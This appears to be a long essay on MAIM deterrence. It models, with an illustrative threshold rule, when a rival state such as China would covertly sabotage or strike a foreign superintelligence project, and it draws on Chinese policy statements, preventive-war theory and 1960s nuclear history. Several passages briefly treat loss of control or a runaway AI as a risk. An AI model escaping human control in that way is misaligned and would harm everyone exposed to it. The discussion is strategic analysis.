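Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said of China's own research at a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it over "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). An adviser who expected an intelligence recursion soon, and thought it dangerous, would be unlikely to say this.

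Xi Jinping presented openness as the centre of China's AI strategy in a July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, reads the speech as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. If Xi believes such a lead is not decisive, he has little reason to threaten sabotage. However, Loke infers this belief from the theme of the speech, and Xi would want others to think a few months do not matter because China is a few months behind.

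### Chinese concern about losing control

Fear of losing control of AI, the other possible motive for sabotage, has grown among Chinese experts since 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body. A new version, which the internet regulator released the day after Chen's article, lists loss of control as a core risk. Martin notes that the new version is guidance, not law.

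At an earlier November conference organised by the same regulator, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a report that went further, warning of risks to strategic stability and "even human survival", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Even within the Shanghai conference report, contributors disagree about how far this concern has spread. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still mostly mean control of information when they talk about safety, and that loss of control is largely absent from AI companies' priorities. He expects proposals based on that risk to win little support in China. Paul Triolo came away more impressed, and recounts a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Their accounts differ partly because Graylin describes companies and regulators, while Triolo concentrates on the laboratories and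 institutes that study safety, which have grown quickly.

The experts who worry most about AI would not be the ones to order sabotage, although they may advise those who would. Their warnings also cover China's own AI. Someone who fears that any advanced system could escape control has a reason to want common rules, and may see little point in attacking one country's project.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

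The case that China is not racing rests mainly on how its government wants AI to be used. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had won, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

Part of that debate was about how to translate a Chinese term. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then used it for projects whose data centres would have 1,024 chips each, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The same funding round also covered the metaverse.

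The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (September 2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies competing to make AI cheap, get people using it, and put it into cars, phones and robots. It names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who talk about AGI as a turning point.

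The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues the opposite. It traces the goal of AGI from a 2017 national plan, through an AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It argues that the party regards deployment and frontier research as parts of one strategy, since deployment brings in money and political support while research leads towards AGI. If so, the use of AI in factories is not evidence that Beijing does not care about AGI.

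This is a good objection to the sceptics, but parts of the positive case are weakly supported. Several of the official passages concern large models or AI agents and do not mention AGI. The essay also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, saying that AGI is certain and artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal. It takes this as a sign of what "the Party-state now views" as attainable, but a company executive's opinion does not show what the Politburo believes.

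The Chinese government's own wording became clearer in March 2026, when its 15th Five-Year Plan undertook to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (quoted in translation in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). The same passage mentions general-purpose large models separately, so Qian argues that 通用人工智能, the term translated as AGI, can no longer safely be read as just general-purpose AI. Still, the plan commits only to exploring pathways, and its executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that transformative AI is close.

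Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 surprised people who thought Chinese companies were not working at the frontier. By September 2026, an article in The Wire China was blaming this misconception on analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in deployment to mean that China was "not AGI-pilled". The models show that the companies are ambitious and capable, but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi expects to happen if an American company gets to superintelligence first.

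A five-year plan is good evidence of what officials want to encourage, and Chinese laboratories use its language when they ask for support. But it contains many hopes, and its promise to explore AGI includes no date and no assessment of what a foreign AGI would do to China.

### What money and executives can show

Chinese spending on AI looks small beside American spending. According to ChinaTalk, the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for AI and related industries, and Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware. Together these promises come to roughly $45 billion a year. Brookings puts the announced AI spending of four American companies at $650 billion for 2026, about fourteen times as much. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese investors and uses Chinese promises from early 2025.

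A gap like this could mean that China's leaders do not believe in AGI, or that they believe in it but cannot buy enough chips. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued against the second explanation by noting that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused. The sceptic reasoned that someone who expected AGI soon would have put them together. That inference was reasonable at the time but is weaker now, because Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on American-designed chips, which they accessed through partners abroad, and wanted more of them.

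Executives speak more plainly about AGI than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." But executives also have investors to impress, and Qian notes that one of the most cited interviews came just before the company, Z.ai, sold shares to the public. Wu made an argument popular with investors, that wages make up half of the world's output, so a machine able to do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. His argument is a commercial reason to build AGI and doesn't mention a need to stop anyone else.

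Chinese researchers also tend to mean something different by AGI. Graylin found that companies define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Many of the scientists Qian discusses think real intelligence requires a body. In their account, a robot acts in the world and uses the results to improve the model that controls it. This loop is much slower than software rewriting software, because someone has to build the robots and wait for them to act.

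Such ideas have reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng sees AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Nobody outside the leadership knows how much of this view Xi accepted, but a leader who did accept it would expect a gradual takeoff. He might want AGI very much and still not consider an American data centre an emergency.

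Some Chinese laboratories are doing work that looks like the start of American-style recursive self-improvement, though the two described here did not use that term. Qian reports that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Chinese engineers may learn how quickly AI can improve AI before their government has a theory about it, and their experience could eventually change what the government believes.

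A government's desire for AGI is some evidence that it fears a rival getting it. In 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and a leader who wants an advantage will presumably dislike seeing a rival get it. But people also dislike losing contests that they expect to survive. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng describes the AI contest as a competition for customers, mainly in other countries. A country losing that kind of competition would cut its prices before resorting to bombing.

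### A small test: Claude Mythos

China has already faced an American model that it could not match and had reason to fear. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to more than 40 organisations to strengthen their defences. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said it amounted to a new strategic deterrent, and that China's systems would look like a sieve to an attacker who had it.

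Zhou proposed that China use its own equivalent of Mythos to find its vulnerabilities first. He was also selling such a tool, which 360 launched that day and which he said had equal capabilities, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), a company announcement on a Chinese business site. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that a co-founder of Z.ai similarly promised in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. A commentary in China-US Focus treated the episode as a chance to break Western technological monopolies.

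So the public response was to catch up and repair the defences, as one would expect from a fast follower. But Mythos is a mild test of MAIM, because it finds flaws that people can patch and its Chinese competitors thought they were only months behind. A project that threatened to leave China permanently helpless would give its leaders a much stronger motive for sabotage, and they might be unable to catch up.

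### Talks, export controls and the absence of a public threat

Xi visited the United States in late September 2026. The two governments held what China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called "the first AI Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xie said the next round, in November, would be about preventing misuse. He described the relationship as a race "of catching up with one another". A fast follower would also want the leader to see it that way.

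Speaking to Newsweek, Xie also warned Washington against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI. He wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race.

Xie tied the talks to misuse and incidents, which are worries about present-day AI as much as about future systems. As reported, he neither asked the United States to halt a project nor named an intelligence recursion as a red line, so the talk of brakes does not necessarily show a wish to slow the leading projects.

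In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China was also considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology, according to Graylin and colleagues. Officials had earlier met major technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models. They may not have known of the plan, or officials may still have been debating it. Such controls would be hard to reconcile with Xi's talk of openness, and would suggest that Beijing thinks some of its AI is too valuable to share. But a government could adopt them to protect its own technology without holding any view about American superintelligence.

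Chen, Guo and Xie each had an occasion in September to warn the United States against building superintelligence, but none of them threatened sabotage in their reported remarks. A government could still have made such a threat in private, and covert sabotage works better unannounced. China also appears to have some of the means to carry out sabotage. Martin mentions leaked documents that seem to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. However, those documents concern power grids and similar infrastructure, and a government may be able to attack a data centre without believing that it needs to.

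This evidence gives Delaney's 70 percent estimate little direct support. It concerns what China will expect if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so China's calm in 2026 does not refute it. But anyone who accepts the figure has to argue from China's interests and how its leaders might come to see them, because their public statements do not yet express that fear.

### A Chinese project as Washington might see it

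American leaders talk about the stakes of AI in much starker terms. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, and that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said it was important to stay ahead of China. A government that believed Trump's statement literally would have a strong reason to sabotage a Chinese project that was about to win.

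Yet these officials wanted America to go faster. Chen Qingrui (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Trump also said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Washington may therefore doubt that a Chinese project would bring decisive advantage because it expects to get there first, a reason that has little to do with takeoff or nuclear weapons. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, which slows Chinese AI without the risks of attacking it. Officials who trust those controls may see no need to prepare an attack.

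Outside government, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a framework for the risks of Chinese AI in June 2026. It covers military power, hacking, censorship, influence campaigns, espionage and industrial dominance. These dangers can grow for years without reaching a point at which an American president would have to strike. Amodei goes further and says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, but he is an executive whose company competes with Chinese ones.

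Americans might also stay confident for longer than they should. Qian warns that Western analysts look for terms such as AGI and recursive self-improvement, which Chinese researchers have little reason to use. If a Shanghai laboratory automated its research and described the result as progress towards the state's targets for AI adoption, Washington might treat it as industrial policy. The surprise over Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 suggests that such mistakes are easy to make, even about models that anyone can download.

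### Russia

Russia's position is almost the reverse of America's, because Russia has little prospect of even following the leaders closely. A country that expects to have good AI of its own in six months can wait without losing much, but one that expects to remain years behind whatever it does gains nothing by waiting. Sabotage is one of the few ways it can slow the leaders down.

This argument is about Russia's position, and much less is known about what its leaders believe. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. No head of state has come closer to publicly stating a belief in decisive advantage. But he said it years before ChatGPT, in a talk meant to encourage the students to study science, so it is poor evidence of what he would risk now to stop an American company.

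Russia may also hope to get from China the AI it cannot build itself. Graylin and colleagues list Russia among the reported founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China set up in July 2026 with 28 other countries to share training and AI capacity. If Moscow expects China to supply it with AI nearly as good as America's, then, like a fast follower, it has less reason to fear an American lead. That would make it less inclined to attack an American project, at least while China keeps up and remains willing to share.

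## How a rival's belief decides whether it attacks, tolerates or ignores a project

A rival attacks a foreign project if it damages the project or its supplies, whether with a computer virus or a missile. It tolerates the project if it responds without attacking, for example by watching the project, preparing defences, copying its models or protesting. It ignores the project if it doesn't respond. China's public response to Claude Mythos counts as toleration, since Chinese companies proposed to repair their systems and build an equivalent.

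Whether a government attacks, tolerates or ignores a rival's project depends on the likely consequences of attacking as well as on its beliefs about the project. A government that fears the project may still tolerate it because an attack could start a nuclear war. A sceptical government may attack anyway because a little covert sabotage has almost no downside.

### A threshold for each kind of attack

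Let p be the rival's own estimate of the probability that the developing state will dominate it if it does nothing. V is how bad that would be. For any given attack, s is the share of the risk that the attack would remove, and C is its expected cost, including the danger of escalation. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of pV. The attack reduces that loss by spV, so it beats inaction when

spV > C, or equivalently p > C/(sV).

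In this example, V is 100. If covert sabotage removes a tenth of the risk (s = 0.1) at a cost of 0.3, its threshold is 0.3/(0.1 × 100) = 0.03, so it makes sense for a rival that sees more than a 3 percent chance of domination. If a missile strike removes half the risk (s = 0.5) at a cost of 10, its threshold is 10/(0.5 × 100) = 0.20.

A rival whose p is slightly above 0.20 would still prefer covert sabotage. The net gain is 50p − 10 from the strike and 10p − 0.3 from covert sabotage, so the strike is better only when p exceeds about 0.24.

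| Rival's p | Net gain from covert sabotage | Net gain from a missile strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.2 | −9.5 | No attack |
| 0.05 | +0.2 | −7.5 | Covert sabotage |
| 0.22 | +1.9 | +1.0 | Covert sabotage |
| 0.60 | +5.7 | +20.0 | Missile strike |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The pattern depends only on missile strikes being much more dangerous than covert sabotage, relative to the risk each removes. As a rival's doubt grows, it then loses its reason to launch missile strikes while it still has a reason for covert sabotage.

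The rule also distinguishes tolerating a project from ignoring it. Suppose that better decoys and more secure communications would remove a fifth of the risk at a cost of 0.1. These measures are worth taking if the probability that the project brings decisive advantage is above 0.005, so a rival that puts it at 0.01 would leave the project alone but still prepare for it. Most such preparations also help against other dangers, which lowers their effective cost. Ignoring the project would make sense only if a government were extremely confident that it would not bring decisive advantage, perhaps because the government thought the whole method was a dead end.

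### Costs and effects that move the threshold

The main downside of a missile strike is the risk of escalation. In the example, C = 10 could represent a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war twice as bad as domination (0.05 × 200). If the rival put that chance at 10 percent, the threshold for striking would double to 0.40. At 25 percent, the threshold would reach 1, so even a rival certain of domination would gain nothing by striking.

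China may have particular reason to worry that a strike would escalate. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American commanders who saw missiles heading for a data centre in Texas might have to decide how to respond before they found out what the missiles carried.

Covert sabotage carries much less of this danger. States already hack each other, while a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI industry would break with all recent practice. A commenter on Delaney's essay adds that American hawks would have to argue against people who wanted only to sabotage China's projects in return. Washington could retaliate in a way that fell well short of war.

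The downside of an attack also depends on other events. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. If an existing war cut the added downside of a missile strike from 10 to 4, the threshold for striking would fall from 0.20 to 0.08, even though the rival had learned nothing new about AI.

An attack removes less risk the faster the project recovers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly and whether slow-moving governments would develop the methods in time. Project security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in foreign governments.

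Cheaper training would make attacks less effective. Delaney's reader estimates that if the cost of training a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years. A state could hide a project of that size, so an attack on its known data centres would remove less of the risk, and the threshold would rise.

### What a doubtful rival might still do

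Suppose a rival at p = 0.05 tampers with an American company's training runs. The company loses some months of work, finds the intruders and improves its security. A more frightened rival would move on to attacking power plants and then to missiles, but this one stops because escalating further isn't worth it. The state developing superintelligence would then face only a recurring nuisance, which is not enough for MAIM because it depends on the prospect of a wrecked project.

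The reader who commented on the cost of training thinks there is about a 95 percent chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage, but only about a 20 percent chance that it would use direct strikes. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between them is consistent with the threshold rule.

A rival could have reason to sabotage a project covertly even if it did not fear domination. The same reader thinks that China's desire for strategic parity would probably be enough to make it try to weaken American projects or steal from them. For example, a rival might dismiss domination but see a 50 percent chance of losing influence and allies, a loss of 20 on the same scale. Under the rule, covert sabotage would then be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, more than its downside of 0.3. A missile strike would be worth 5, half its downside. Even if the rival were sure of this lesser loss, the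 strike would only break even.

A fast follower has an additional reason to hold back if sabotage would interrupt its supply of models to copy, because the lost copies count toward C. If they are worth 0.5, C for covert sabotage rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.08. A fast follower with a belief of 0.05 would then tolerate a project that a state with the same belief but no copies to lose would sabotage.

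*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would have to rely solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Under the example's numbers, rivals who put the probability of decisive advantage between 0.03 and 0.20 would also have no attack worth making, because they are worried enough for covert sabotage but not for missiles.

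A low threshold also leads to many unnecessary attacks. If a rival gives each of twenty projects a 5 percent chance of leading to domination, it would have reason to sabotage all twenty. Each attack might be a sensible precaution, but if the rival's estimates are accurate, about nineteen of the projects would not have led to domination.

### What belief in decisive advantage leaves open

The rival's p is its estimate of the probability that the project succeeds, that success brings decisive advantage, and that the developing state uses that advantage against the rival. If the rival puts these at 50, 20 and 50 percent, each given the ones before it, then p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it became 90 percent sure of decisive advantage and kept its other estimates, p would rise to about 0.23, still slightly too low for a missile strike to be better than covert sabotage. Belief in decisive advantage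 may therefore be necessary for the most severe attacks but not sufficient.

Whether the developing state would use its advantage is a political question. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory nearly certain, from an overwhelming one, which allows victory with almost no losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might still hesitate to overthrow the Chinese government if a confrontation would make it lose trade, divert resources from rapid growth or put some American cities at risk. He also notes that Washington has pursued regime change before. A second reader of Delaney's essay thinks Washington would not do so in China, and that a reasonable member of the Politburo should expect the same.

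The possibility of losing control of the AI adds to the risk a rival sees in a project. A rival might see a 1 percent chance of domination by the American government and a further 4 percent chance that a runaway AI would do equal harm. If sabotage reduced both risks by the same proportion, this rival would behave like one that saw a 5 percent chance of domination and no risk of a runaway AI. But if tampering made the AI harder to control, sabotage would increase the risk of a runaway AI, which is the larger of the two.

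People within a government also disagree about p. Suppose one adviser puts it at 0.6 and another at 0.01, and the leader thinks the first has a 10 percent chance of being right and the second a 90 percent chance. The leader's average estimate is then 0.069, which is high enough to justify covert sabotage but far too low to justify a missile strike. Neither adviser would recommend only covert sabotage. The leader might also prefer to wait and find out which adviser is right.

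These are all estimates and may be badly wrong. Kreps and colleagues include an essay in which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

### Why a promise of restraint may fail

If attacking would do so much damage, the two states should be able to find an agreement that both prefer. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, under very broad conditions rational states have some settlement that would leave both better off than fighting.

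*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with a strong state that has an 80 percent chance of defeating a weak one. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. The strong state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war and the weak one 20 − 10 = 10. Any agreement that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. He argues that unequal growth in power does not by itself explain why rational states fight, because they could adjust their bargain as power shifted if they could rely on each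 other's promises.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when such promises fail. The temporarily strong side could use its strength now to secure a good outcome, so the weaker side has to promise it at least as much in the future to prevent this. But if the weaker side becomes much stronger very quickly, it is "certain to want to renege". The temporarily strong side can foresee this, so it acts while it still can. Powell finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars and behind pre-emptive attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first.

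An example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose the developing state and its rival share something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything for the ten years, and each would lose a total of 100 from the war. The rival would expect 500 − 100 = 400 from fighting. An even split for ten years would give it 500, so it prefers peace as long as it expects the split to last.

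If superintelligence will leave the rival unable to resist after the first year, the developing state can promise to continue sharing but will have no need to keep the promise. The most it can hand over in advance is the first year's 100, which is less than the 400 the rival expects from fighting now. So the rival fights, even though both states would do better under a promise the rival could trust.

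If power shifts gradually, the developing state can keep the peace by making a concession each year. Suppose the rival's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year. After one year of peace, it could still fight over the remaining nine years and would expect 0.45 × 900 − 100 = 305. If the developing state gives it 95 in the first year, waiting is worth 95 + 305 = 400, the same as fighting at once. In practice, these concessions might be access to chips, markets or AI models.

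Doubt can have the same effect as a gradual shift. Suppose the sudden shift will happen only with probability p, and otherwise the even split continues. If the rival waits, it gets 50 in the first year and has a 1 − p chance of another 450, for an expected total of 500 − 450p. Fighting is still worth 400. The rival therefore fights only if p is greater than 100/450, or about 22 percent. This is the threshold rule again, with C = 100, V = 450 and s = 1. A rival that puts p below 22 percent would leave the developing state alone without any promise or payment.

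A worried rival and the developing state would both prefer a guarantee to fighting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the general problem, which is that both states know a guarantee will be worthless once one of them is dominant. Delaney considers building the guarantee into the technology. The United States could make rules for its AI that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits on itself.

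### A visible project with an uncertain effect

Unlike the economic growth that lets some countries overtake others, superintelligence would be something a state chooses to build. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from such choices, especially military investments. In their account, an opponent has a reason to attack if the investment would shift power by more than a preventive war would cost. If it would shift power by less, the threat of war is not believable.

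Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails in this second case if everyone can see the investment. A state has no reason to invest if it knows its opponent would detect the investment and attack. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to make it and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. The opponent knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists.

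MAIM's advocates hope for the peaceful outcome, in which large, visible projects within rivals' reach discourage both sides from beginning a bid for superintelligence. But in Debs and Monteiro's theory, the rival is unsure whether a state has made the investment. With AI, the rival may be able to photograph the data centre from space and still not know how much the AI will shift the balance of power. If it expects a small shift, better photographs will not make its threat of sabotage credible.

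This uncertainty could make war less likely. Most models of preventive war assume that states can foresee changes in power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in its model, but fewer than the older models predict. A government that judges AI by its record so far would be forecasting much like the states in this model, although its estimates would be least reliable if an intelligence recursion broke the trend.

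Uncertainty can also make a government more inclined to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that it might increase the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. Both effects fit the threshold rule, because admitting ignorance raises a low estimate of the chance of domination and lowers a high one. For example, a sceptic who starts at 0.01 and an alarmist who starts at 0.6 might both move to 0.1. The sceptic would then begin covert sabotage, and the alarmist would give up the missile strike.

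The simple rule leaves out the cost of tolerating a project. *War as a Commitment Problem* describes a route to war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat with the expected cost of eliminating it. A rival that lived beside a superintelligent power might need new submarines, decoys and cyber defences every few years. If a missile strike would save the rival an expected 2 on such defences, the strike's effective cost would fall from 10 to 8 and the rival's threshold from 0.20 to 0.16. A rival that felt secure because of its nuclear weapons might therefore reconsider tolerating the project if protecting those weapons became too expensive.

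### When RAND expects preventive attacks

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: what sort of shift in power a state expects, how well the available attacks would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the opponent seems inevitable.

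The threshold rule includes all four conditions in a simpler form. The expected shift affects both p and V, s is the effectiveness of an attack, and C is what the rival would lose by attacking. Believing that conflict is inevitable raises p, because the rival then expects the developing state to use any advantage it gains. It may also lower C, because the rival expects a war whether or not it attacks now. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands as well as armed conflict, so a leader who expected blackmail but not invasion would meet this condition.

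They find the highest risk of attack where leaders believe AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. According to Clark, slow diffusion into the economy and armed forces would reduce the risk, because a state that was behind would feel it had time to catch up. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage also recommended more aggressive responses.

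Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats from the state that is behind. Differences in belief may help explain the finding. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, while one that does not must rely on forecasts and intelligence reports. The leader may also be able to attack more effectively and at less risk by using its AGI, which would give it a lower threshold for attacking as well as a higher p.

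To make attacks less tempting, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across hardened data centres with spare capacity. If that cut the share of risk a missile strike removed from 0.5 to 0.2, a rival would have to put the probability of decisive advantage above 0.50, rather than 0.20, for a strike to be worthwhile. A rival at 0.1 would not have launched missiles even before the hardening, and one between 0.20 and 0.50 would no longer have reason to. Even a rival at 0.6 would switch to covert sabotage if that still worked as well as before, because sabotage would bring a net gain of 5.7 and the strike only 2. Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposed MAIM, instead recommends leaving projects vulnerable, to keep the threshold for attacking low enough that the threat is believable.

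### Delaney's three premises

In December 2025 Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave MAIM roughly a one in four chance of restraining the United States. He multiplied his probabilities for three premises: that China would expect to be disempowered (70 percent), that it would then seriously delay American AI (60 percent), and that the United States would then back down (60 percent).

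Delaney chose 70 percent because he expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of AI as its effects grow, although they may still find speculation about decisive advantage hard to accept. For the second premise, he thinks China has strong strategic reasons to attack but may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. For the third, he expects Americans to care more about avoiding a major war than about gaining supremacy. But American leaders might think that giving in would look weak, or they might continue the work in hardened or scattered data centres.

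The two readers who replied to Delaney's essay take opposite views of its first premise. One is about 90 percent confident that China will worry enough to sabotage American AI, because hacking and biological weapons will force its leaders to take AI seriously before any recursion begins. This requires less than Delaney's premise does, since a government can fear hackers without expecting to lose power. The other reader doubts that a group of ageing party leaders will put much faith in such an outlandish idea, especially when Chinese technology executives can always assure them that they are only a little behind. This reader expects the leaders to track the possibility but not to risk a war over it.

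If the second reader is right and the first figure is only 20 percent, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 7 percent. This assumes that China would behave exactly as Delaney expects if it did believe in the danger.

But the rival might not behave the same way. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, though his multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because he defines the second and third figures as conditional on the earlier premises. The problem arises when someone changes one figure and leaves the others alone.

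Suppose sceptical Chinese leaders would change their minds only after dramatic evidence, such as an American AI breaking into their military networks. In the few cases where they came to expect disempowerment, they would then be strongly convinced of it. The second and third figures might rise to 80 and 70 percent, making the total about 11 percent. If the leaders instead came to that belief reluctantly and remained divided, the same two figures might fall to 40 and 50 percent and the total to 4 percent.

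The second and third premises are also connected because, as Delaney notes, China may be less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Suppose a public promise to retaliate left only a 40 percent chance that the United States would back down. That alone would reduce his total from 25 to 17 percent. If China took the promise seriously and the probability of the second premise also fell to 40 percent, the total would be 11 percent.

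The calculation also counts only sabotage by a China that expects disempowerment. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China holds this belief, and that without it China would still have a 10 percent chance of delaying American AI by six months, perhaps through cyberattacks intended to preserve parity. The probability of serious sabotage would then be 20 percent, with 12 percentage points (0.2 × 0.6) from the case where China expects disempowerment and 8 (0.8 × 0.1) from the case where it doesn't. But in the second case China would have little reason to move on to more severe attacks, so the United States might repair the damage, improve its security and continue.

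## What past attacks and war games show about acting on an uncertain threat

Several governments have had to decide whether to wreck a foreign nuclear programme, though none has had to make that choice about a superintelligence project. They had to act on incomplete intelligence before the weapon existed, or accept a stronger opponent. Some leaders felt sure that the weapon threatened their country's survival, but in the early 1960s American officials disagreed about whether a Chinese bomb would matter much. Their choice is therefore the closest precedent for a rival that doubts superintelligence would bring decisive advantage.

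### Kennedy's alarm and the search for a way to attack

Mao Zedong ordered China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. By the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, American analysts expected a first test within a few years. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history drawing on declassified documents, quotes an adviser's recollection that Kennedy thought the test would probably be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme.

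Kennedy reached this view before anyone in his government had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Many of the specific fears were political. In a 1961 report, the State Department predicted that a test would impress China's neighbours, who might then loosen their ties with Washington, and CIA analysts warned that other countries would want bombs of their own. These dangers were much smaller than the loss of power that MAIM assumes a rival will fear.

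In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and blockades to air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against open force by the United States alone, because China might retaliate and might not keep a treaty it had signed under threat. They thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between a wider war and a quick Chinese surrender.

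In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", since the countries without them shouted the loudest. The Soviet Union shared a long border with China and was quarrelling with it, but Khrushchev professed much less fear than Kennedy did. He may have understated his fear for diplomatic reasons. According to Burr and Richelson, discussing action against a fellow communist state would have been too politically damaging for him.

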